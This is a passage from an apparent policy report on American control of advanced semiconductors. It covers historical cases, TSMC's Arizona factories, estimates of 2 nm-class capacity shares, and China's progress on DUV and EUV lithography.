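The monopoly gave Washington less influence over Moscow than one might expect. Stalin blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949, when only the United States had the bomb, and the Americans and British responded with an airlift. He also rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. Under the plan, the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from this period that such radical schemes can win broad support, but that the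 support can be "tenuous and cynical".

The bomb may have discouraged a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, but the absence of an invasion is poor evidence of this if Stalin had no plan to invade. CIA analysts judged at the time that Soviet moves were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West, and Steury writes that later research has vindicated them. Waltz regarded the postwar world as bipolar even when only the United States had atomic weapons. The atomic monopoly did not make the world unipolar, which supports his warning against ranking states by a single capability.

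The Soviet response supports the expectation that a rival will balance by building its own capabilities. Stalin pushed for a bomb in 1945, when much of his country was in ruins, and he had no commercial reason to pay for one. The Trust was already buying ore, but his main concern was the weapon the Americans had just used. However, this is an easy case for structural realism, because a potential enemy that has just destroyed two cities is unusually frightening.

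Britain fits the expectation that allies hedge. Its government decided to build a bomb in January 1947, five months after the Atomic Energy Act cut it off from American research, while remaining a close American ally. The timing suggests that Britain was responding to the cut-off as well as to the American lead. The atomic bomb case contradicts the expectation that balancing fails when the gap is large enough, since the Soviet Union closed the gap in four years.

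### How Japan took over memory chips

American companies treated chip technology differently. AT&T, whose Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, licensed it to firms of any nationality for a nominal fee and gave seminars on how to make it. In the 1950s and 1960s the Japanese government essentially forbade foreign companies to invest in the country. American firms could therefore make money there only by exporting chips or selling their technology to Japanese companies (Langlois and Steinmueller 1999), and many sold the technology.

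Japan's great success came in dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. DRAM is a standard product, so buyers can switch between makers, and the maker with the lowest price and fewest defects tends to win. Each generation stores about four times as much as the last. *Strategy and Circumstance* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999) gives the highest market share that each country's firms reached in every generation. The introduction dates in the table come from Douglas Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996).

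| DRAM generation | Introduced | US firms (%) | Japanese firms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 1970 | 95 | 5 |
| 4K | 1973 | 83 | 17 |
| 16K | 1976 | 59 | 41 |
| 64K | 1979 | 29 | 71 |
| 256K | 1982 | 8 | 92 |
| 1M | 1985 | 4 | 96 |
| 4M | 1989 | 2 | 98 |

These shares leave out the chips that IBM and AT&T made for their own use. Irwin puts the American share of the DRAM market, counting all generations then on sale, at 70 per cent in 1978 and 20 per cent in 1986, while Japan's rose from under 30 to 75 per cent. The market for all types of chip shifted more slowly. American firms had over 60 per cent of it at the end of the 1970s and Japanese firms less than 30. By mid-1985 each had about 45 per cent, and Japan then took the lead. The American share fell to a low of 37 per cent in 1989, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Semiconductor Jujitsu*.

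American chipmakers blamed the Japanese government. Its best-known programme, for Very Large Scale Integration (VLSI), ran from 1976 to 1979 under the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). MITI gave $200 million, plus interest-free loans, to Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC, Toshiba and others, which set up joint laboratories to work on manufacturing methods and circuit design. The American industry association claimed that state help from 1976 to 1982 totalled between $507 million and $2 billion. Irwin calls the support "modest at best" and points out that in 1986 the American government spent ten times as much as Japan's on chip research, though mostly for defence.

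Irwin gives more weight to money and timing. From 1978 to 1985, Japanese firms put about 28 per cent of their sales into new plant and equipment, compared with 16 per cent for American firms. Most of the Japanese firms were large electronics groups with close ties to banks, so they could keep investing through a recession. Specialist American chipmakers cut back in the slump of 1974–75 and could not meet demand when it recovered, and Japanese firms filled the gap with 16K chips. The same thing happened after the slump of 1981–82. Japanese chips were also more reliable. Langlois and Steinmueller put their defect rates at between a half and a tenth of American ones.

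### The 1986 agreement

In 1985 American chipmakers filed complaints that Japan kept out foreign chips and that its firms were "dumping", or selling abroad below a fair price. American officials estimated a fair price that included a profit of at least 8 per cent, so a firm could be found to be dumping without selling at a loss. The one Japanese firm with verifiable figures had earned more than 8 per cent. But the threat of heavy duties gave Washington a strong bargaining position, and Japan signed an agreement in 1986.

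Under the agreement, the US Commerce Department set a minimum price each quarter for each Japanese company's chips in the American market. Washington also expected Japan to stop dumping in other countries. In a secret side letter, the Japanese government recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign firms would have slightly more than 20 per cent of Japan's chip market within five years. Washington treated this as a promise, but Tokyo denied making one. In April 1987 President Reagan put 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools, the largest such action against Japan since the Second World War.

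MITI could raise export prices only by getting companies to make fewer chips, so an American demand for fair trade produced something like a cartel. The price of a 256K chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 two years later. Irwin argues that this was mainly because demand for computers surged at the same time as the production cuts. Japanese firms made an estimated $1.2 billion in 1988 from 1M chips alone. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) concludes that the price floor hurt American industry more than Japanese industry. Japanese firms made about 90 per cent of the memory chips covered by the floor, and Japanese computer makers could still buy chips at lower prices at home.

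None of the American firms that had left DRAM came back. In 1989 American computer makers, angry about the cost of memory, organised against the price floors, and Washington dropped the floors when it renewed the agreement in 1991. The renewed agreement moved the market-share target into its main text. Foreign firms' share of the Japanese chip market rose from 8.5 per cent just before the 1986 agreement to 20.2 per cent at the end of 1992.

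### How American firms regained the lead

Losing the lead in DRAM did not make American firms fall behind in every other chip. Many people had feared it would, because firms perfected new manufacturing methods on memory. But DRAM made up only 7 per cent of American chip purchases in 1985, and firms such as Intel learned the same lessons by making processors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions. Processors depend more on clever design than on cheap production, and the boom in personal computers made them very valuable. By 1996 American firms made 72 per cent of the world's processors and related chips, and Japanese firms 21 per cent. In 1998 Intel's sales exceeded those of the next three chipmakers combined.

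American factories improved too. The share of their chips that worked rose from 60 per cent in 1986 to 84 per cent in 1991, though Japanese factories reached 93 per cent. Langlois and Steinmueller still think luck mattered at least as much as strategy, because demand moved towards products that American firms already designed well.

Competition from elsewhere in Asia also weakened Japan. The higher prices that followed the 1986 agreement encouraged South Korean firms to enter the market sooner, and by 1995 Samsung sold more DRAM than any Japanese company. Taiwan specialised in foundries, which spared American designers the cost of a factory, so many new American chip companies never built one. The United States regained its lead in ownership and design but lost some of its lead in manufacturing at home, and so came to depend on Taiwan for its most advanced chips.

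Of the five expectations, this case most clearly supports the one about the spread of technology, since Japan overtook the United States in memory within two generations but never in processors. It partly supports the idea that Washington overuses its leverage. The agreement covered the prices of Japanese exports to other countries, the European Community complained, and a trade panel found in 1988 that Japan's monitoring of those prices broke world trade rules. But American computer makers did more than foreign resistance to get the price floors removed. Japan's behaviour also looks like hedging, because it built its own industry while relying on American technology and military protection. However, its firms had an obvious commercial motive, so the case cannot show that they were trying to escape American power.

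### A rival in a commercial market

Like the Soviet Union, China is a military rival. Unlike Japan in 1986, it does not rely on the United States for its defence, so Washington has less hope of negotiating limits on Chinese production. But China, like Japan, buys and sells chips in a commercial market. A chip embargo therefore takes sales away from American firms and leaves them to Chinese ones, whereas no American company lost customers because Washington kept the bomb to itself.

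Chips also go out of date much faster than bombs. The Soviet test in 1949 ended the American monopoly for good, because even a crude atomic bomb can destroy a city. A memory chip loses most of its market once the next generation stores data more cheaply, so chipmakers must renew their manufacturing process every two or three years. That helps a state that restricts supplies to a rival, because the rival may match one generation but lack the machines for the next.

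It also gives the rival repeated chances to overtake. Japanese firms had learned to make low-power CMOS circuits for pocket calculators, while American firms preferred an older method that was cheaper at first. By 1984 CMOS cost less, and much of what the Americans had learned about the older method was obsolete.

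## TSMC in Arizona: who controls the most advanced chip factories?

Muhanna's first indicator, American control of sub-3nm fabrication, covers only the newest generation of chips, and chipmakers have to win their lead again with each generation. The largest attempt to bring this fabrication to the United States is a group of factories that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, is building near Phoenix, Arizona, at a planned cost of $265 billion. None of them makes sub-3nm chips yet. Intel makes them in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, but mostly for its own products.

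### What the process names mean

TSMC calls its 4, 3 and 2 nm-class processes N4, N3 and N2. Below 2 nm, companies count in ångströms, or tenths of a nanometre, so TSMC's A16 is nominally a 1.6 nm process and Intel's 18A a 1.8 nm one. These names are labels rather than real measurements. If they were measurements, moving from N2 to A14, TSMC's next full generation, would roughly double transistor density, because (2 ÷ 1.4)² is about 2. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei promised an increase of close to 20 per cent. The names are also unreliable for comparing companies, since the transistors in Intel's 18A are not necessarily smaller than those in TSMC's N2.

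TSMC's "2nm family", the first class of its manufacturing processes that counts as sub-3nm, includes N2, a refined version called N2P, and A16. The 2 nm label roughly coincides with a change in the transistor's gate, the part that switches the current on and off. In older designs the gate wraps around three sides of a thin fin of silicon, while in 2 nm-class designs it completely surrounds stacked sheets of silicon, so less current leaks when the transistor is off. But Samsung had already adopted the surrounding gate in its 3 nm generation, so the boundary between the 3 nm and 2 nm classes is partly a matter of naming.

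The indicator also measures processes more advanced than those used for most AI hardware. Nvidia used a 4 nm-class process for its Blackwell accelerators and chose a 3 nm-class one for their successor, Rubin. A country could therefore fail the sub-3nm test and still make most of the accelerators now in use.

### The Arizona timetable

TSMC chose Phoenix in 2020 and planned to spend $12 billion there. It later raised the figure to $65 billion, then to $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. The full plan includes 12 chip factories and packaging plants, according to the US Commerce Department's July announcement, published by its standards institute, NIST. At the groundbreaking for the fifth factory on 4 December, President Trump said the investment was $365 billion. TSMC then told Reuters that it had not added to its planned investment, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks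 ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

| Arizona plant | Process | Stage in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First factory | N4 | Producing | Since late 2024 |
| Second factory | N3 | Building complete, machines going in | Second half of 2027 |
| Third factory | N2 and A16 | Under construction | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth factory | 2 nm class or later | Early site work | No date |
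| Fifth factory | 2 nm class or later | Ground broken on 4 December | No date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction | Before 2029 |

Apple expects TSMC's first Arizona factory to make more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026. However, one device can contain several chips, and Apple has not said what share of its supply this is.

Builders finished the structure of TSMC's second Arizona factory in 2025, but TSMC must install the machines and adjust them until the line produces working chips consistently. Customers then have to test their own designs on it. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported that machines would start going into the second factory in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027. On its October earnings call, TSMC said the second factory would reach volume production in the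 third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of schedule. If the third took as long after its first machines arrived, it would reach volume production around the middle of 2028. TSMC has committed only to the end of the decade for the third factory, and a process that is new to the site could well take longer.

### Taiwan's head start

TSMC began mass production of N2 in the last quarter of 2025 in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan. The process brought in 3 per cent of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8 per cent in the third, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of the October call.

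Analysts measure capacity in wafers a month. A wafer is a silicon disc 30 centimetres across, large enough for hundreds of phone processors or about sixty of the biggest AI chips. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, relays an estimate that capacity for 2 nm chips will reach nearly 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. SemiWiki, an industry website, has collected forecasts ranging from 80,000 to 140,000. Actual production has been lower. TweakTown cites a Taiwanese newspaper report of 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month during the build-up.

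TSMC expects the annual capacity of its N2 family to more than double in 2027, before any Arizona factory is due to make N2 chips. The company plans to build 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next several years. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in July that the United States was unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026). Kung has an interest in reassuring Taiwanese voters, but TSMC's construction plan supports the claim.

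Cost is a weaker obstacle than it once seemed. TSMC expects its newer overseas factories to reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points over the following years, which it can afford with a gross margin of about 66 per cent.

### Intel and Samsung

Intel once led the world in chip manufacturing but lost that position because of long delays to its 10 nm generation. It is trying to regain the lead with its 18A process. It makes 18A chips at Fab 52 in Chandler, which became fully operational in October 2025, and its Panther Lake laptop processors reached the market in early 2026. This is the most American production of 2 nm-class chips by location and ownership.

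Intel says that Fab 52 can start more than 10,000 wafers a week, or roughly 40,000 a month. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's fab roadmap examined* points out that this is the factory's capacity once fully ramped up, not its current output, and that Intel expects 18A yields to reach the industry standard only in early 2027. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, so a factory with a poor yield has fewer chips to sell from the same number of machines and wafers.

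Published yields are hard to compare because they depend on the size of the chip. In the simplest model, defects fall on the wafer at random, and one defect ruins a chip. If 70 per cent of chips measuring one square centimetre work, only 0.7⁸, or about 6 per cent, of chips measuring eight square centimetres will. Designers of large chips avoid such losses by including spare circuits and switching off the faulty ones. Before TSMC's N2 process entered mass production, Taiwan News reported that its yield was near 70 per cent, and press reports have put the yield of Samsung's 2 nm process at about 50 to 60 per cent. Neither figure is much use for judging how well a factory would make AI accelerators unless the size of the chip is known.

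Samsung's 2 nm-class process also reached the market in early 2026, in the Exynos 2600 processor for its own Galaxy S26 phones. Samsung makes that chip in South Korea, but it is also equipping a factory in Taylor, Texas. The Texas factory has a large outside customer, Tesla, which signed a $16.5 billion contract in 2025.

Intel has had more trouble attracting outside customers. A foundry has to give other companies accurate design rules and software models of its process, but Intel developed 18A mainly for its own engineers. An analyst writing on SemiWiki in early 2026 expected outside customers to favour the next process, 14A, and reported that Intel would pay for 14A capacity only once they had signed up. The analyst also said that many companies were looking into Intel's factories to please the Trump administration. That could bring in early orders, but customers with products to launch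 will still want to know the yield.

### Packaging brings the chips back to Taiwan

An accelerator begun in Arizona is finished elsewhere. TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), places the processor and stacks of fast memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon, which carries thousands of fine connections between them. It then mounts the assembly on a base that plugs into a circuit board. A fault at this stage can waste a costly processor and all the memory around it, so customers are slow to trust a new supplier.

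Industry estimates usually put TSMC's share of this kind of packaging at roughly 90 per cent. The share would be much lower if the estimates included every method called "advanced", since Intel and several Asian packaging companies have their own. But Nvidia designed its accelerators around TSMC's CoWoS method, and TSMC does most of that packaging in Taiwan. When TSMC began making Blackwell wafers in Arizona in 2025, it still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging.

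The gap should narrow, as TSMC aims to have CoWoS packaging running in Phoenix before 2029, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). In June 2026 TSMC also signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor, an American packaging company, to expand this work in the United States. Intel already packages chips in New Mexico. Until the new lines are running, though, the United States cannot turn wafers from Arizona's N4 factory into Nvidia accelerators at home in large numbers.

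### Taiwan holds on and Washington pulls

The delay in Arizona is partly deliberate. In 2025 Taiwan's parliament passed a law that bars TSMC from taking its most advanced process abroad and requires government approval for its foreign investments. The ban applies only to the newest process, so its scope shifts as TSMC introduces new ones. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab* explains that once A14 is running in Taiwan in 2028, TSMC will be legally free to make N2P and A16 in Arizona. Taiwanese officials have since described a stricter rule, under which factories abroad would stay two generations behind. Under either rule, Arizona can make very advanced chips only after Taiwan does.

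Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) reported that the cabinet repeated this promise after TSMC added $100 billion to its American plans. The policy resembles the hedging that realists expect from allies, except that here the ally relying on American protection is also the supplier. Allowing some factories in the United States keeps Washington satisfied, while holding back the newest process gives it a continuing reason to defend the island.

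Washington has used both tariffs and subsidies to draw chip production to the United States. Under the trade deal it announced with Taiwan in January 2026, a Taiwanese company building chip factories in the United States could import up to 2.5 times their planned capacity without paying the special tariffs on semiconductors during construction, and 1.5 times once they were complete. TSMC can therefore ship more from Taiwan free of these tariffs if it builds larger factories in the United States. The deal also includes $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC considers an additional USD100 billion investment into Arizona fabs* notes that this largely consists of plans already announced, including roughly $100 billion from TSMC.

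The tax code also encourages companies to build, by letting them claim back 35 per cent of what they invest in an advanced chip factory if construction begins by 31 December 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth factory 27 days before the deadline, though the timing may be a coincidence. The 12 planned facilities cost an average of about $22 billion each, so the credit could be worth more than $7 billion for one of them.

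Direct subsidies have done less to guarantee output than one might assume. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, reports in *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) that by April 2026 the Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion of the $31.2 billion it had awarded under the CHIPS Act of 2022. About 60 per cent of the money paid, $7.865 billion, went to Intel. The department normally pays when a company reaches a milestone, such as installing equipment or producing a minimum number of chips. In August 2025 it removed Intel's remaining milestones, took 9.9 per cent of the company's shares and declared all six Intel projects complete because Intel had already spent enough on them.

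The shares rose in value from $8.9 billion to about $44.6 billion by mid-July 2026. But Intel no longer has to report progress on the milestones, so the government gave up one way of making sure that the factories produce chips. The Commerce Department also cancelled research awards worth $7.8 billion, out of the $11 billion that Congress had provided, and cancelled or paused the awards in a programme meant to build up American chip packaging. GAO warned that without a detailed plan to replace these efforts, the country could remain reliant on others.

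### Three ways to count the American share

A rough estimate of the US-controlled share of the world's 2 nm-class capacity at the end of 2026 starts with 100,000 wafers a month for TSMC in Taiwan and 40,000 for Intel in Arizona. Samsung's figure is less certain, but 20,000 in South Korea is a reasonable assumption, which brings the world total to 160,000.

Two further rows are projections. The first assumes that TSMC's capacity in Taiwan doubles by the end of 2027 and all other capacity stays the same. The last row assumes that TSMC reaches 300,000 wafers a month, with 30 per cent of that capacity in Arizona, and adds 20,000 wafers for Samsung in Texas. Wei said in 2025 that the Arizona site would have 30 per cent of TSMC's 2 nm and later capacity once it was complete. Ownership here means where a company has its headquarters, since TSMC's shareholders live all over the world.

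| | World total, wafers a month | US share by location | US share by ownership | Share the US could legally obstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 160,000 | 25% | 25% | Nearly 100% |
| End of 2027 | 260,000 | 15% | 15% | Nearly 100% |
| Arizona plan complete | 380,000 | 39% | 11% | Nearly 100% |

The first two shares are equal today because Intel owns the only such factory in volume production in the United States. They fall equally in 2027 as Taiwan expands, then diverge because TSMC and Samsung will own most of the new American capacity. If control is measured by location, the last row looks like a great success for the United States, but by ownership the country will have lost more than half its present share.

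The current figures also vary widely with the inputs. The American share by location is 11 per cent if Intel is running at only half its capacity and TSMC is at the top of the forecasts, and 29 per cent if Intel is at full capacity and TSMC is at the bottom of the range.

The last column is so high because all these factories use American machines and design software, which gives Washington a legal basis for restricting what they make and for whom. Other countries have similar vetoes. The Dutch government could block exports of the EUV machines that all three companies need, and Taiwan could block exports from TSMC's factories there, which have over 60 per cent of today's capacity. Several countries can each have close to 100 per cent by this measure, so a high figure shows only that production would be difficult if Washington opposed it, not that Washington could order the factories to make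 more chips.

Control also depends on who operates a factory. In October, Wei said that TSMC was discussing using capacity at Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build, but that TSMC would have to run any factory involved. The plant could then be in the United States and have an American owner, but work only as long as a Taiwanese company chose to operate it. In *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, Chen (2026) describes TSMC as increasingly open about the bargaining power that its lead provides.

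### Why the forecasts for 2030 look different

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in 2024 that the United States was on track to make roughly 20 per cent of leading-edge logic chips by the end of the decade. A report the same year by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' lobby, forecast that the American share of advanced chipmaking would be about 28 per cent in 2032, counting everything below 10 nm.

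That definition includes several generations that the indicator leaves out. TSMC uses a similar one, 7 nm and below, and chips in that range brought in 79 per cent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The 2 nm process accounted for only 8 of those 79 points. A forecast for "advanced" chips is therefore mostly about older factories. Taiwan and South Korea already have a great many of these, so the American share of the total changes slowly. But the 2 nm class started from nothing in 2025, so one big Intel factory can account for a quarter of it.

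This also explains why the 39 per cent in the last row of the table doesn't contradict the forecasts of 20 and 28 per cent. Both forecasts were made before TSMC added $200 billion to its Arizona plans, and both include N4, which Phoenix already makes. On that wider definition, the United States could reach 28 per cent with little 2 nm-class production.

### What would count as control

The United States would be keeping control of the most advanced chipmaking if it could do without Taiwan. A year after Taiwan's factories stopped, plants on American soil would have to be able to supply at least half of the packaged 2 nm-class chips that American designers had been buying, and to bring the next generation into production without TSMC's engineers in Hsinchu. Half is a judgement, but it should be enough to protect military orders and the most important data centres while other customers waited.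 The ability to deny chips to other countries is too easy a test, because the United States and some of its allies already pass it. Having factories in the United States is also not enough if their chips go to Taiwan for packaging.

By that standard, the United States does not have control in December 2026. On the figures above, the loss of Taiwan would remove more than 60 per cent of the world's 2 nm-class capacity, along with most 3 nm production and most CoWoS packaging. Intel would have the largest remaining factory, but it would be busy making Intel's own processors, and its yield would still be below normal.

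Nvidia and AMD couldn't simply send their designs to Intel, because engineers lay out a chip for one company's process. Moving it to another means redoing and retesting much of the work, which is expensive enough that the Commerce Department paid one subsidised company $32.1 million to support it. Building more factories would take even longer. Wei estimates that developing a new technology, preparing the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years.

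TSMC's N4 factory in Phoenix might keep running for a time, but the company's research and most experienced staff are in Taiwan, and the factory's customers would need somewhere else to package the chips. The United States could still forbid sales to China, but most of the chips it had been restricting would no longer be made.

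## ASML and China's lithography programme

TSMC, Intel and Samsung all print their 2 nm-class chips with ASML's EUV machines, and China has never received one. The lithography indicator for digital unipolarity is met as long as China produces little innovation in EUV or more advanced lithography. By late 2026 China had an EUV prototype that could generate light but could not make chips, and a state-owned company was building small numbers of the older DUV machines. Whether that counts as little innovation depends on how far these machines are from daily use in a factory.

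### How an EUV machine prints a pattern

An EUV machine makes its light from molten tin. A generator shoots about 50,000 droplets of tin a second, each thinner than a human hair, into a vacuum chamber. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, then a much stronger one turns the disc into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which a curved mirror gathers and sends into the rest of the machine.

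Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum, and ASML uses mirrors where a DUV machine has lenses. The light bounces off a mask, a mirror that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. More mirrors shrink the image to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer. The mask and wafer move in step so that a narrow band of light sweeps across each chip.

Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70 per cent of EUV light. After eleven reflections, roughly the number in ASML's machines, about 2 per cent of the light is left (0.7¹¹). The light source therefore has to be very powerful to expose wafers quickly enough to justify a machine that costs more than $200 million.

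Chipmakers accept this waste because shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The narrowest line that a machine can print in a dense pattern is roughly *k* × λ ÷ NA. Here λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics focus on the wafer, and *k* depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and have an NA of 1.35, which gives a limit of about 36 nanometres, though chipmakers get about 38 in practice. A standard EUV machine has an NA of 0.33 and a limit of about 10 nanometres, and chipmakers get about 13. The best DUV machines are called immersion machines because they need a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to reach an NA of 1.35.

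### Why only ASML sells one

Commercial development of EUV began in 1997 with an American consortium, EUV LLC, which ASML joined in 1999. ASML shipped demonstration machines from 2006, a full prototype in 2010 and a machine for volume production in 2017. Samsung and TSMC started using that machine commercially in 2019. These dates come from *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in June 2026. ASML could afford so many years without a commercial product partly because Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in the company. Its Japanese rivals, Canon and Nikon, never brought an EUV machine to market.

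A new competitor would also have to find suppliers. ASML has about 5,100 of them, and each EUV machine contains more than 100,000 components. A subsidiary of the German company Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors. It works only with ASML, which owns 24.9 per cent of it. ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else.

### American parts and Dutch licences

Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013, develops and builds the light sources in San Diego. Those parts give Washington a legal basis for restricting exports of the machines from the Netherlands. American export law covers foreign goods that contain more than a certain share of controlled American parts, normally a quarter, and some goods made with American technology. In 2023 Washington cut the permitted share to zero for certain DUV machines going to advanced Chinese factories, unless the exporting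 country had its own controls on them. The Dutch government could therefore either restrict exports of those machines itself or let Washington do it.

The Dutch government has itself chosen most of the restrictions on ASML's sales to China. Under American pressure, it blocked the sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019. In 2023 it began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, and in 2024 it extended the requirement to two older models. But China had time to stock up, and imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. Some Chinese factories can still buy the NXT:1980Di, an immersion machine capable of 7 nm-class production.

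Washington would find it hard to use its strongest means of pressure, stopping Cymer from supplying ASML, because that would also stop new EUV machines from reaching Intel and TSMC's factories in Arizona. American power over ASML therefore works best as a threat that both sides expect will never be carried out, which gives the Dutch some room to refuse American demands.

### How SMIC makes 7 nm chips without EUV

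Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, makes 7 nm-class chips on immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The finest lines on these chips are about 20 nanometres wide or less, roughly half the minimum width a DUV machine can print in one exposure. SMIC therefore builds each fine pattern out of coarser ones, a technique called multipatterning.

One way is to split the pattern between two masks. The factory prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in the gaps. The machine has to place the new lines within a few nanometres of where they belong, and engineers call this placement error overlay. Another way needs only one exposure for the lines themselves. The factory prints a set of ridges, covers them with a thin film, then removes the ridges, leaving only the film on their sides. Each ridge leaves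 two thin walls, which act as a stencil for etching lines at twice the original density. Repeating the process gives four lines for each ridge, though the factory then needs further exposures to remove the lines that the design does not use.

These methods slow production. ASML's best immersion machines expose 330 wafers an hour, so they can complete a layer that needs four exposures on only about 80 wafers an hour. The methods also lower yield, because each added step can ruin chips. If ten layers each needed four exposures instead of one, and each of the thirty extra exposures spoiled 1 per cent of the chips, about 74 per cent would survive those exposures. If each spoiled 2 per cent, only about 55 per cent would. SMIC does not publish the real figures.

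TSMC began its own 7 nm production in 2018 with DUV machines, so the technique can work commercially. It switched to EUV for its 5 nm generation in 2020. SMIC has continued without EUV, and Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor uses its newer N+3 process. AI Futures Project doubts that SMIC has reached a viable yield at 5 nm. Poor yield is an even greater problem for AI accelerators, which are far larger than phone processors.

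Chinese engineers deserve credit for these chips, but they used imported lithography machines to make them. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes China's 7 nm chips to DUV machines that it stockpiled from ASML before the restrictions took effect. Multipatterning suits China's other toolmakers because it replaces finer printing with more etching and thin-film deposition. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, Chinese suppliers had over 40 per cent of their home market for etching and deposition equipment in 2025, but only 18 per cent for lithography, and most of that was for older chips and packaging.

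### Five DUV machines a year

In July 2026 Reuters reported that China had started mass-producing its own immersion DUV machines. The report, carried by the Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), names the maker as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state-owned shareholders set the company up in 2023 with 7 billion yuan, or about $1 billion. It took in engineers from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), long China's main lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei.

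Aishengna's planned "mass production" is small compared with ASML's output. Aishengna plans to build about five machines in 2026, less than 4 per cent of the roughly 130 immersion machines ASML supplies in a typical year. It plans to build 20 in 2027, but ASML plans to raise its immersion capacity by 30 per cent that year. That increase alone, about 39 machines, would be nearly twice Aishengna's planned output.

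The first customers are the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported at the end of July that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines, whereas Reuters had reported that delivery was expected during the year. In both accounts, the machines are being tested. They reportedly print 28 nm-class features in one exposure and could reach 7 nm with multipatterning, but Aishengna has not published their speed or overlay. Many critical parts still come from Japan, and late deliveries of parts have limited production in 2026. Japan could therefore stop the programme's output with its own export controls.

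China began trying to build its own lithography machines before the Netherlands blocked an EUV sale, as structural realism would predict. Beijing founded SMEE in 2002 to make DUV machines, and its 2015 industrial plan set EUV as a goal. But Chinese chipmakers showed little interest in SMEE's work. The company built a prototype for 90 nm chips in 2011 but sold almost no machines, because ASML's were faster and wasted fewer wafers.

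The effort grew sharply only after the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in September 2020. The toolmaker SiCarrier was founded in 2021, its subsidiary Yuliangsheng in 2022 and Aishengna in 2023. Since the end of 2025, Beijing has also required chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. A purely commercial buyer would refuse to pay for this kind of balancing. The Chinese state feared dependence early, but its companies acted on that fear only after the cut-off and then the purchasing requirement.

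### An EUV prototype and a 15-watt light source

China's EUV programme is much further from a usable machine. A laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025, and Reuters revealed it that December. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor and produces EUV light, but by August 2026 it had not exposed any wafers. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people familiar with the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

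The engineers built it partly with components from old ASML machines and parts bought second-hand through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and learn to reproduce them. People on the project said that it would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. This fits Gilli and Gilli's argument that practical knowledge is hard to steal from files, but it also shows that hiring people who have the knowledge is a way round that obstacle.

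In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate EUV light source. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that it produces just over 15 watts and that 90 per cent of its components are domestic. ASML's commercial sources deliver roughly 600 watts. With the same mirrors and film, a 15-watt source would take 40 times as long to expose a wafer.

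EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) gives further company specifications, apparently for the same system: a 1,000-watt laser and more than 100 hours of continuous running. At the system's efficiency of 1.5 per cent, Langdao would need a 40-kilowatt laser to produce 600 watts of EUV light. Other Chinese teams have done better on individual measures. Researchers at Harbin Institute of Technology have reached about 100 watts by a different method. A group under Lin Nan, a former ASML scientist, has converted 3.42 per cent of its laser's energy into EUV light; a commercial source needs about 5.5 per cent.

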